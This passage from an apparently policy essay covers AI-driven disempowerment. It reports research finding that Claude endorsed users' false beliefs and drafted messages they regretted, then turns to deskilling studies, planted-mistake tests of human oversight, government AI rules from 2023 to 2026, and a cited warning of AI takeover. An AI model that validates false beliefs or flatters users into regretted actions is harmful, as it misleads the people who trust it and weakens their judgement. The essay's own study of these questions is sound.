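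These rates are low, but if an assistant held 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion. The researchers think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to tell it. In the cases they found, some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

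Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of the total. The overall rate therefore depends on what people use Claude for. If programmers doubled their use, it would fall even if the risk in other conversations stayed the same.

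The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but with only four levels, that is a loose test. A classifier that rated every conversation mild would fall within one level of every human rating except severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. They also examined each conversation in isolation and studied only Claude, but they published their prompts so that other companies can repeat the analysis.

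### The trend over a year

The trend analysis covered over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain the whole increase. Signs of actual harm increased in the summer, then declined towards the end of the period.

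The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it happened gradually over several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings.

Better software could produce such a trend by itself. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations, of which 100 have disempowering potential and 4,000 are complaints about simple failures. If the next model fixes those failures and the complaints stop, the same 100 conversations make up 1.7% of the ratings instead of 1%. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and do not attribute the increase to any single cause. Measuring the trend more reliably would require random samples of all conversations, taken the same way each year.

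### Whether people lose skill after relying on AI

The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen, and in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by about 8 percentage points. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors performed without the software once they were used to it.

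Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the introduction and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

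The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal differences, longer trends and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which suggests that any additional growths they missed were mostly less dangerous ones, though the numbers are small.

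That review found no other study with direct evidence of clinical skill loss. Researchers have since used prospective designs, planning the comparison before they collect the data. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, for example, uses a measure from Norway's national registry, the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a prospective trial found that doctors neither gained nor lost skill, so the overall evidence is inconsistent.

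If the Polish result does reflect an effect of AI, regular unaided practice may not be enough to prevent a decline in performance. In the second period, the doctors still performed 648 of 1,382 examinations, or 47%, without the software. The safeguard suggested earlier for the benefits office would give caseworkers far less practice, since they would decide only one claim in fifty unaided. But the doctors may have lost attention more than skill. Someone who expects a machine to point out growths may search less carefully when it is off. A reminder might correct that within a week, while rebuilding a lost skill would take much longer.

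The study cannot distinguish these explanations. It also cannot give a yearly rate of loss like the 8% that Sahoo assumes, because one comparison over a few months does not show whether the decline continued, stopped or reversed. To find out, researchers would have to follow doctors for several years and test some after retraining.

### Testing whether people still catch mistakes

A doctor who performs well with the AI switched off may still accept its mistakes when it is on. The forum post on measuring disempowerment proposes testing directly whether people rubber-stamp an AI system's decisions, by sending them cases they should flag and checking whether they do.

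The benefits office could estimate how many mistakes its caseworkers miss by planting 100 mistaken recommendations a year and withdrawing them before they reach any claimant. Suppose caseworkers overrule 1,000 recommendations in year ten, all of them mistaken. If they catch 80% of the planted mistakes, the system probably makes about 1,250 real ones, and 250 get through. If they catch only 20%, it probably makes about 5,000, and 4,000 get through. The office's ordinary statistics, including the overruling rate, would be the same in both cases.

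Real wrongful refusals may be too rare for auditors to find any in a sample of 1,000 files. Planting mistakes also avoids this problem, because the office can choose how many to plant.

A reply to the post accepts the idea but warns that such tests will favour failures that are expected and easy to define. They also leave out the institution around the caseworker. She may spot a mistake and say nothing because she fears liability, or she may report it to a manager who takes months to respond. A fuller test would follow some planted cases through to a correction and record how long that took.

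### Why a measured decline may still go unnoticed

Suppose the caseworkers catch 80 of the 100 planted mistakes in year one and about four fewer each year after that. With only 100 cases, chance alone can easily move the result by six points from one year to the next, so a manager who compares each year with the one before never sees a clear decline. If she instead compares year six, when they catch about 60, with year one, the drop is more than three times what chance would typically produce.

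Each new manager also tends to treat the conditions she finds on arrival as normal. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called a similar habit "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of its career as the natural level, and so underestimated how much had already been lost. A target tied permanently to the first year would help the benefits office, provided the office measured its performance before it came to rely on the system.

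Whether people notice a change also depends on the categories an indicator uses and how often it is updated. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the figure covers only one company. Even so, a government that collected such a number once a year could have missed most of the rise while it was happening.

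An indicator based on a threshold can jump even when the underlying work changes slowly. In a hypothetical company, AI does between 20% and 50% of the work on each project in February, with projects spread evenly across that range. By August, its share of every project has risen by 8 points. If AI "leads" a project when it does more than half the work, the share of projects it leads has gone from zero to about 27%. That jump is a poor guide to the pace of change, but it would probably attract more attention than a rise in AI's average share from 35% to 43%. A government could deliberately use a threshold to make a slow decline easier to notice, for example by recording each year whether the benefits office can clear a normal day's claims without AI and reporting the first year it fails.

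People may also overlook a loss because they like what comes with it. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as having moderate or severe potential to disempower them, and to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when users had acted or made judgements against their own values, and those users had often expressed regret. Users who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. But these ratings suggest that people notice a decision they regret more readily than a change in what they believe.

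Companies often train AI assistants with preference models, which predict the replies that people will favour. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. Training on people's immediate preferences may therefore do little to correct the problem. A satisfaction survey at the benefits office could fail in the same way, since most claimants would be pleased to wait less and could not tell whether anyone had read their file.

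### From reliance to loss of control

People can lose a skill without losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on those judgements. A doctor who finds fewer growths without software may still serve her patients well as long as the software works. The loss becomes serious when the software fails, or when someone has to judge whether it is wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, told CBS News that there may then be no human left who can fix the problem.

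Adding up individual cases of reliance on AI also doesn't measure how much control people have over institutions. Sharma and colleagues write that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment. A citizen might understand her country well, know what she values and vote accordingly, yet have little influence on a government that no longer needs her work or taxes. Another might let an AI assistant write every message to her friends without weakening any public institution.

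Sharma and colleagues expect people working with AI to displace people working alone before AI replaces both. If the people working with AI win because they are faster, even though their work fits human values less well, institutions could drift from those values while people still hold all the jobs. The researchers note that members of Britain's House of Commons already appear to use AI assistants to help write their speeches. Whether this weakens anyone's influence depends on who decides what the speeches argue, which can't be determined from the text alone.

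*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions for a permanent loss of control. People must have lost meaningful influence, and they must have no realistic means of ever restoring it. The paper adds that dependence on AI need not lead to either. The conversation data and the colonoscopy study relate to a small part of the first condition, and Anthropic's figure shows only that one company delegates more work than before. None of this evidence tests whether people could restore their influence after losing it.

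A government could test for a loss of human influence on a small scale by trying to change a policy. For example, a minister might decide that the benefits office should treat a particular illness more generously. The office would record how long decisions took to change, what the change cost and whether staff could check the results without the AI system. If similar changes took two months in the first year and two years in the tenth, that would be much better evidence of lost control than a fall in how often staff overrule the AI system. Slow courts or a shortage of money could also cause delay, so the government would need to compare the office with others that had not adopted AI.

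These comparisons become harder as AI spreads. Once nearly every office uses AI, few will be left to compare against, and an office that did not measure its performance before adopting it cannot go back and do so. Offices would therefore have to start collecting these figures before anyone could show that there was a problem. Whether the law should require them to publish the figures is a separate question.

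## What governments did about AI from 2023 to 2026

If policy myopia shapes how governments handle AI, we would expect them to act quickly on vivid harms and put off slow ones. Their record since 2023 fits this only in part. The European Union postponed duties that would help people stay in control of AI decisions, and the United States government relied on promises from companies. But California and China adopted rules against harms that build up slowly, without waiting for a disaster.

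### Ten measures and what prompted them

| Measure | Date | What prompted it | Harm addressed | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, including safety testing | October 2023 | General concern about new models | Dangerous capabilities | At once, until January 2025 |
| Companies' safety promises at the Seoul summit | May 2024 | General concern about new models | Severe risks from advanced AI | Voluntary |
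| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | June 2024 | No single incident | Error, bias and over-reliance on AI | December 2027 and August 2028, after a delay |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Warnings about future models | Disasters caused by the most advanced models | January 2027 |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | April 2026 | Signs of emotional dependence | Dependence and weaker relationships | July 2026 |
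| EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | July 2026 | Spread of "nudification" apps | Sexual abuse | December 2026 |
| White House accord with AI companies | September 2026 | Calls for oversight after AI-enabled hacks | Safety failures at AI companies | Voluntary |
| California SB 947 | September 2026 | Union campaign | Dismissal by software alone | July 2027 |
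| California SB 951 | September 2026 | Union campaign | Unexplained job losses to automation | January 2027 |
| Votes in 43 US cities to restrict data centres | November 2026 | Construction nearby | Local effects of data centres | Varies |

Three of the ten measures responded to harm that people could already see: the European ban on sexual images, the White House accord and the local votes on data centres. Four deal at least partly with slow erosion: the European duties, the Chinese rules and the two California laws. The other three aim to prevent disasters that have not happened: the executive order, the Seoul promises and New York's RAISE Act, which makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These proportions depend on which measures were selected, so they are weak evidence about governments in general. But the four measures on slow erosion show that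 governments sometimes address such harms.

Salience bias explains the measures against future disasters better than a short horizon does, but salience does not guarantee lasting protection. President Trump revoked the executive order. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) counts both the Seoul promises and the White House accord as failed self-regulation.

### One European law with two timetables

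The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to delay its special duties for "high-risk" systems. For systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and public benefits, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

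The delay covers the requirement to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. That requirement is in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter (European Commission, *Article 14*), and the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI output. The postponed rule is therefore aimed at what went wrong in the benefits office, where caseworkers gradually stopped overruling their system.

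The same amendment bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment took force, and legislators wrote in the preamble that there was an "urgent need" for it. As salience bias would predict, they prohibited a vivid harm within months but allowed a slow one to grow for another sixteen months.

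They also had a practical reason to treat the two differently. Technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late, and companies would have paid heavily to meet duties that nobody had yet defined, while a ban needs less preparation. This was a fair reason not to start in August 2026, but the Union had known the date for two years. A short planning horizon would lead a government to neglect a distant deadline in this way, although standards for human oversight may simply be hard to write.

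European institutions can move quickly when they want to. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council had both adopted it by 29 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started.

The delay also permanently exempts more systems than the old timetable would have. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already in use when they start, unless its design changes significantly. Companies can keep selling new copies of an exempt system, so a hiring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2030 without meeting the oversight duty. For many products the exemption may be short-lived, because developers update AI systems often.

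The exemption gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply. If the benefits office bought its system in August 2026 and did not change the design, it could run the system for four years before the duty applied. Even then, the law would require the office to have competent overseers, but not to keep them in practice at deciding claims without the system.

A smaller change bears directly on institutional capacity. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it. The amendment requires them only to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The Commission had wanted to remove the obligation on organisations altogether (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026), but legislators kept this weaker version.

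However, the EU kept some rules on schedule and strengthened enforcement. Duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect as planned in August 2026. The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for advanced AI, inspect companies and impose continuing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another extension if standards are late again. Companies may doubt this because the old dates were fixed too.

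### California's workplace laws

California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate the decision with supporting information, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate or cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use it. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* sets out these rules. They go further than the signature the benefits office requires of its caseworkers, because the reviewer has to find evidence rather than just approve the decision.

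Newsom had vetoed a broader bill with the same name in 2025, which would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and performance evaluation. *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, from PYMNTS, notes that under the narrower successor a manager can support a dismissal with performance reviews. The provisions that National Law Review describes would not stop an employer from having AI write those reviews. A manager could then use one AI system's judgement to confirm another's without forming any opinion of the worker.

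SB 951, which Newsom signed the same day, is mainly a measurement law. When AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, the employer must report how many people the layoff affects, their occupations, and the functions the technology will take over. The state will publish summaries. This would give California a public count of some of the work that moves from people to machines, which is close to the economic indicators that Kulveit and colleagues want. But the law applies only to layoffs large enough to require advance notice, so the count would leave out an office that stops replacing its caseworkers as they retire.

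Other laws in the package limit what professionals may delegate to AI. Hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, and lawyers may not hand it core work such as drafting briefs.

A sustained campaign is a more likely cause of these laws than any single incident, because the legislature had already passed a broader bill in 2025. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* suggests that complaints at Meta may also have played a part. Employees there said AI tools had disproportionately picked people on medical leave for layoffs. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's union federation sponsored SB 947 and SB 951, and that the Chamber of Commerce opposed both because of compliance costs and possible penalties. This fits Jacobs's account of organised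 groups, and it suggests that if AI weakened the unions, workers would lose backing for laws like these.

### China's rules on companion AI

China regulates AI services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. The rules concern a slow cultural harm. Officials issued them on 10 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), and they took effect on 15 July.

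Providers must not encourage emotional dependence or emotionally manipulate users into irrational decisions. They must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and step in when someone shows signs of dependence. They must also submit a safety assessment when they launch a service and when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to Hunton's *China's First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*.

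No single disaster seems to have prompted China's rules on AI companion bots. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. Their answers may reflect a passing mood, and the survey did not cover adults, but it measured a change that would otherwise have been hard to see.

The rules don't cover most of the ways gradual disempowerment could happen. They exempt customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research unless the service involves continuing emotional interaction. A Chinese benefits office could delegate all its decisions to AI without breaking the rules. The fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000) when a violation seriously harms someone's life or health, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni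 tehlike*. But officials can also suspend or close a service, which matters more to a large company than a fine.

The same rules strengthen the state's hold on culture. Providers must prevent content that endangers national security and train their systems on data that fits official "core values". Kulveit and colleagues saw this as a risk of letting a strong state police AI-made culture. The rules may reduce people's dependence on AI companions without giving them more influence over the institutions that govern them.

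### Washington and the midterm elections

The federal government adopted nothing comparable. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are responsible for the safety of their own AI. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that the agreement is "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs. The drug regulator has a much wider job, but the centre's budget still limits how much it can test.

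Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, leaving Trump with an opposition legislature for his last two years (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). AI was a prominent issue, and two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected it to do society more harm than good. The most concrete results were local, with 43 cities voting to restrict data centres.

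Data centres are visible and take land and power, so these votes look like salience bias. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, cautions against reading too much into them. Of the measures that passed, 21 were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. A resident may also vote against a data centre out of concern for the local area, without having a view on AI.

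The midterm result makes federal investigations more likely than federal laws. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that a bill must pass both houses and escape a presidential veto, so it is easier to block than to pass. A spokesman for Leading the Future, a campaign fund that wants light regulation, similarly said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

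### Other explanations for inaction

If election cycles cause the neglect, governments that face no elections should do better. China offers some support for this, since its officials went from publishing rules to enforcing them in three months. But they did not regulate workplace delegation to AI, and a one-party state may have other reasons to control what citizens hear from AI. The European evidence points the other way, since the Commission, whose members are not elected to their posts, proposed the delay to human oversight requirements.

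California's example does not clearly distinguish between the explanations either. State law barred Newsom from another term as governor, but Engadget describes him as a potential presidential candidate in 2028. He may have signed the laws because he did not face re-election as governor, or because he was preparing to run for president.

Four other explanations do not depend on myopia at all.

| Explanation | What it predicts that myopia does not |
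|---|---|
| Competition between states and firms | Even far-sighted governments hold back unless rivals accept the same limits |
| Lobbying | Rules are weakest where the firms that would pay for them are best organised, even if the harm is vivid |
| Disputed evidence | Governments that delay also pay for research, and act on the results |
| Honest disagreement about the harm | Patient, well-informed officials still reach different decisions |

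Competition clearly shaped how European officials presented the delay. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) quotes the language of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" that surrounded it. But if competition had been the main cause, legislators would probably have cut the duties instead of delaying them, because companies will face the same costs in 2027. Raposo complains that they mostly did not, and that Brussels only gave itself more time. Late preparation explains a postponement better than fear of rivals does. Competition better explains the Chinese exemptions, because a country would least want to fall behind in work assistants and scientific research.

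Competition also helps explain why California could act alone. A company can train a model almost anywhere, but it cannot easily move a Californian warehouse to Nevada to avoid rules on dismissing workers. Rules on how employers treat local workers are therefore easier to sustain than limits on the technology. This suggests that governments may protect people in their dealings with AI systems without reducing the competition that leads firms to adopt them.

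The evidence on lobbying is mixed, since large sums went to both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others, spent at least $54 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit. Public First, which favours stricter rules and has money from Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans. That figure may overlap with Leading the Future's spending, since Andreessen helped to fund the group.

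Campaign spending did not reliably win elections or secure the winners' support on AI policy. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. He lost, although Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favour of state AI rules that the fund's donors opposed. Of the 48 candidates the fund backed, 41 won, but many were in safe seats. These figures do not measure what companies achieve in private meetings or by drafting standards.

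Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development, argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that a few companies gain a deeper form of influence as schools, hospitals and public offices come to depend on their models. In his view, the companies' choices about design, price and access then start to work like public rules. Populist leaders have different reasons for disliking courts and regulators, but weakening these bodies also frees the companies. On this account, oversight erodes because powerful people want it to, so longer horizons would not help and might even make such people more effective. Fortunato reasons from incentives more than he tests the argument, and Donalds's support for state rules shows that populists and AI companies are only loosely aligned.

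Disputed evidence could justify delay if governments used the time to learn. SB 951 will produce useful data, and the Chinese survey was a modest start. But none of the ten measures funds research on whether people in public offices can still question their AI systems. The European delay gives authorities time to prepare for compliance but includes no trial of whether human oversight works. This counts against the more generous reading that governments are waiting because they are still gathering evidence. Salience bias fits better, since officials rarely commission research on a problem they have not noticed.

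Some of the inaction probably comes from honest disagreement. Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she sees a delay without real reform as a missed opportunity. According to Yeniçağ, many heavy users of companion AI objected to the Chinese rules. Someone who finds comfort in an AI companion can understand the risk of dependence and still want to keep the companion. Neither more information nor longer terms of office would settle that dispute.

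None of these explanations fits all ten measures, and election cycles alone explain little of what governments did. Salience bias accounts well for the European ban and the data-centre votes, organised interests for the California laws, and late preparation for the delay to human oversight.

### If the harm arrives within one term

All of this assumes that the harm is slow compared with politics, which may be wrong. AI progress is often measured by the length of the tasks a system can complete about half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, there would be four doublings during the sixteen-month European delay and twelve during a four-year term. Systems that could do one-hour tasks at the start would be able to do 16-hour tasks by the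 end of the delay and tasks of about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work, by the end of the term.

If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it would grow about fivefold during the delay and about 116-fold over four years. The trend may not last, but Kornbluh reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work.

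In the earlier example, a government that looked four years ahead counted only 100 of the 2,100 wrongful refusals, because they built up over twenty years. If the same sequence took only four years, the government would count all 2,100, so even a short horizon would give it reason to act.

The regulator is in a worse position. It still waits for 100 confirmed cases, which takes about ten months, and then needs five years to make a rule. The rule takes effect almost two years after the last of the 2,100 refusals. A longer term of office would not help, because the delay comes from the procedure.

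Kornbluh quotes a recent warning from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover in the next six to twelve months. Nearly everyone now in office would still be there, so indifference to what happens after they leave could not explain a failure to act on such a warning. Officials may not believe it, or may lack the votes or the means to respond.

But human influence does not necessarily erode as fast as AI improves. Institutions adopt AI through budgets, contracts and retirements, which take years. The benefits office would not lose its experienced caseworkers sixteen times as fast just because a new model could handle longer tasks. The objection from speed is strongest for software and research, where AI systems can take over work within months, and weakest for courts and ministries. AI capabilities could therefore change several times during one term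 of office, while public institutions lose their skills over several terms. Governments would need both quicker procedures and longer planning horizons.

### Attention when it is hardest to use

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that speed could also damage the political system that has to respond. He expects some years to pass between the wide use of AGI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He argues that governments will have to make their most important decisions about AI in those years, when AGI will already have disrupted politics in three ways.

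- **Labour.** AI agents could displace many white-collar workers at once, including wealthy and politically influential ones. Governments might respond with crackdowns on the technology or social policies they cannot sustain.
- **Geopolitics.** Countries without access to the best systems could fall behind quickly. Some might attack a rival before it became too strong.
- **Institutions.** Legislators and officials who already struggle to understand AI would fall further behind it.

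Salience bias would offer no protection in such a period, because AI would be constantly in the news. Reformers often hope that a dramatic incident will make governments act, but Leicht says there will be wake-up calls on all kinds of issues at once, and it will be hard to tell which ones matter. An incident may also come too late for a government to build the skills it needs to respond.

In autumn 2026, public attention to AI was intense, and some of it went to a dispute over what to call the technology. Trump wanted it called "Super Intelligence", and Newsom signed an order that California would keep calling it artificial intelligence (*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026). Newsom also signed the workplace laws that day, so a heated political climate does not rule out careful legislation.

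Leicht concludes that detailed rules for superintelligence are premature because nobody knows enough about it. He would instead prepare by studying and softening the effects on jobs, spreading access to advanced AI between countries, and keeping governments able to understand what is happening, which would protect institutional capacity before it is needed. His advice to postpone the rest is harder to apply to gradual disempowerment, because delegating decisions to AI now could remove the people who are supposed to make the later ones. The advice also assumes that progress beyond AGI takes years, and he accepts that most of his argument would not hold if it were very rapid.

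### The case for faster democratic control

Kornbluh wants to make the democratic process faster. In the United States, Congress has usually passed broad laws and left independent agencies to work out the details. She argues that industry influence and slow procedures had already weakened this system before the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of most agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of the law. An agency that takes years to write a rule and can lose its leaders at any time would struggle to control a fast-changing technology.

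She would have Congress write specific duties into the law and require companies to prove, through independent testers, that their models are safe. Experts would set the detailed standards by a deadline (six months in a plan by Senator Mark Kelly). If the agency missed its deadline, default rules would take effect, as Congress once arranged for hazardous waste. The agency would have its own source of funding, and citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules.

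The automatic defaults address a problem Europe faced in 2026, when late standards became a reason to postpone the duties. A default would have given companies something to comply with in the meantime. But legislators could still have changed the date, because no statute can prevent a later legislature from amending it. In the United States, the Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's veto would make a default hard to enact as well as hard to remove.

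Faster rules also have risks. Six months leaves little time for consultation, and a default written years earlier may not suit the systems that exist when it takes effect. Companies with large legal departments could also adapt to such a default more easily than small companies.

Most of the proposals Kornbluh lists concern sudden dangers. They include a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control, a working off switch for the most powerful models, reports of safety incidents, and hazard levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model could meet all of these requirements and still replace caseworkers' judgement nationwide.

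Faster rulemaking is of limited use if nobody counts the harm. Suppose the regulator in the four-year version of the example could make its rule in six months instead of five years. If it found every wrongful refusal, the rule would take effect after about 245 of the 2,100 wrongful refusals. If it found only one in ten, it would start work much later, and the rule would take effect after about 1,450. None of the proposals on Kornbluh's list would require a benefits office to look for its mistakes.

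## Institutions built to protect long-term interests, and how they fared

Several parliaments have created a commissioner or committee to speak for people who cannot yet vote. If governments neglect slow harms because nobody is responsible for looking ahead, such a body should help. It can also obstruct an elected government, which usually has the power to remove it.

The table compares four of these bodies with the Bank of England, because independent central banks are the best-established way of shielding a long-term policy from the next election. Protecting future generations was not, however, why Parliament gave the bank control of interest rates.

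| Body | Power | Who could weaken it | What it changed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Check, propose and delay bills | Parliament | Bills, through an informal veto by some accounts | Closed in 2006 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Investigate and give opinions, with about 40 staff | Parliament | Environmental protection, to a disputed degree | Became a deputy ombudsman in 2012 |
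| Finland's Committee for the Future | Question the government about the long term | Parliament | Unclear | Still at work |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Advise public bodies and review their conduct | Ministers, through the budget, and the Welsh Parliament | Planning in some public bodies | Still at work |
| Bank of England | Set interest rates | Parliament | Inflation, to a disputed degree | Has kept its independence since 1997 |

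### Israel and Hungary

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had a Commission for Future Generations from 2001 to 2006. It examined bills for their effects on later generations and could initiate its own, according to the World Future Council (2016), which promotes such bodies. An ad hoc Knesset committee chose the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution and law committee and knew how bills passed.

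The commissioner could also delay legislation, and a government that needs a bill by a certain date will often change it rather than wait. This may be why the World Future Council, as reported in NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, argues that the commission had an informal veto.

The Knesset closed the commission after a single term. FDSD, a British charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development, says this was because of the commission's cost and because Knesset members felt it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that the commission did not separate facts from moral judgements and was "depriving us of our role".

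The complaint is serious because people not yet born, unlike a legislator's voters, cannot dismiss a commissioner who misjudges what they will want. Giving an official a veto moves some decisions out of citizens' reach, as gradual disempowerment would. The difference is that a parliament can take this power back, as the Knesset did.

Hungary's Parliament created its ombudsman for future generations in late 2007, by an almost unanimous vote. Individual members had been proposing the idea without success since 2001. According to a presentation published by the OECD, the office did not result from deliberate government policy. The pressure came from a campaign group, Protect the Future, and from the country's president, László Sólyom. Three votes to fill the post failed before Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp for six years on 26 May 2008, the date given in the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future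 Generations' *Annual Report 2009*.

Fülöp had a staff of about 40 by the end of that year, according to Converge, a research project on sustainability. Tóth Ambrusné (2010), in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, described his powers as strong and very specific. He lost those powers before his term ended, when a new law turned the office into a deputy's post under a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights on 1 January 2012.

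The deputy has some power. The commissioner and deputy can give opinions on draft laws that affect future generations, and citizens' petitions to them can lead to a review by the Constitutional Court, according to FDSD. *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (Krajnyák, 2023) credits the office with a continuing influence on environmental protection.

It is hard to know how much the ombudsman's strength contributed to the demotion. Hungary adopted a new constitution in 2011 and reorganised all four of its ombudsmen's offices, so this one may have lost its independence in a reform aimed at something else. Sólyom, the office's most prominent supporter, had also left the presidency in 2010.

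### Finland's committee

Finland's Committee for the Future, created in 1993, has 17 members of parliament and does not usually deal with bills. At least once in each parliamentary term, the government issues a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee prepares Parliament's reply. The committee's counterpart in the cabinet is the prime minister (Parliament of Finland, *Committee for the Future*, 2018), so someone senior has to answer for the report.

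The committee chooses nearly all its own topics and decides how to spend its research budget, which EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* calls modest. It has members from all parties and a basis in the constitution, according to FDSD's *The Committee for the Future, Finnish Parliament researches long-term issues* (2014). Nobody in Parliament has much reason to close it. It is cheap, it cannot stop a bill, and its members are legislators themselves, so nobody can accuse it of outside interference.

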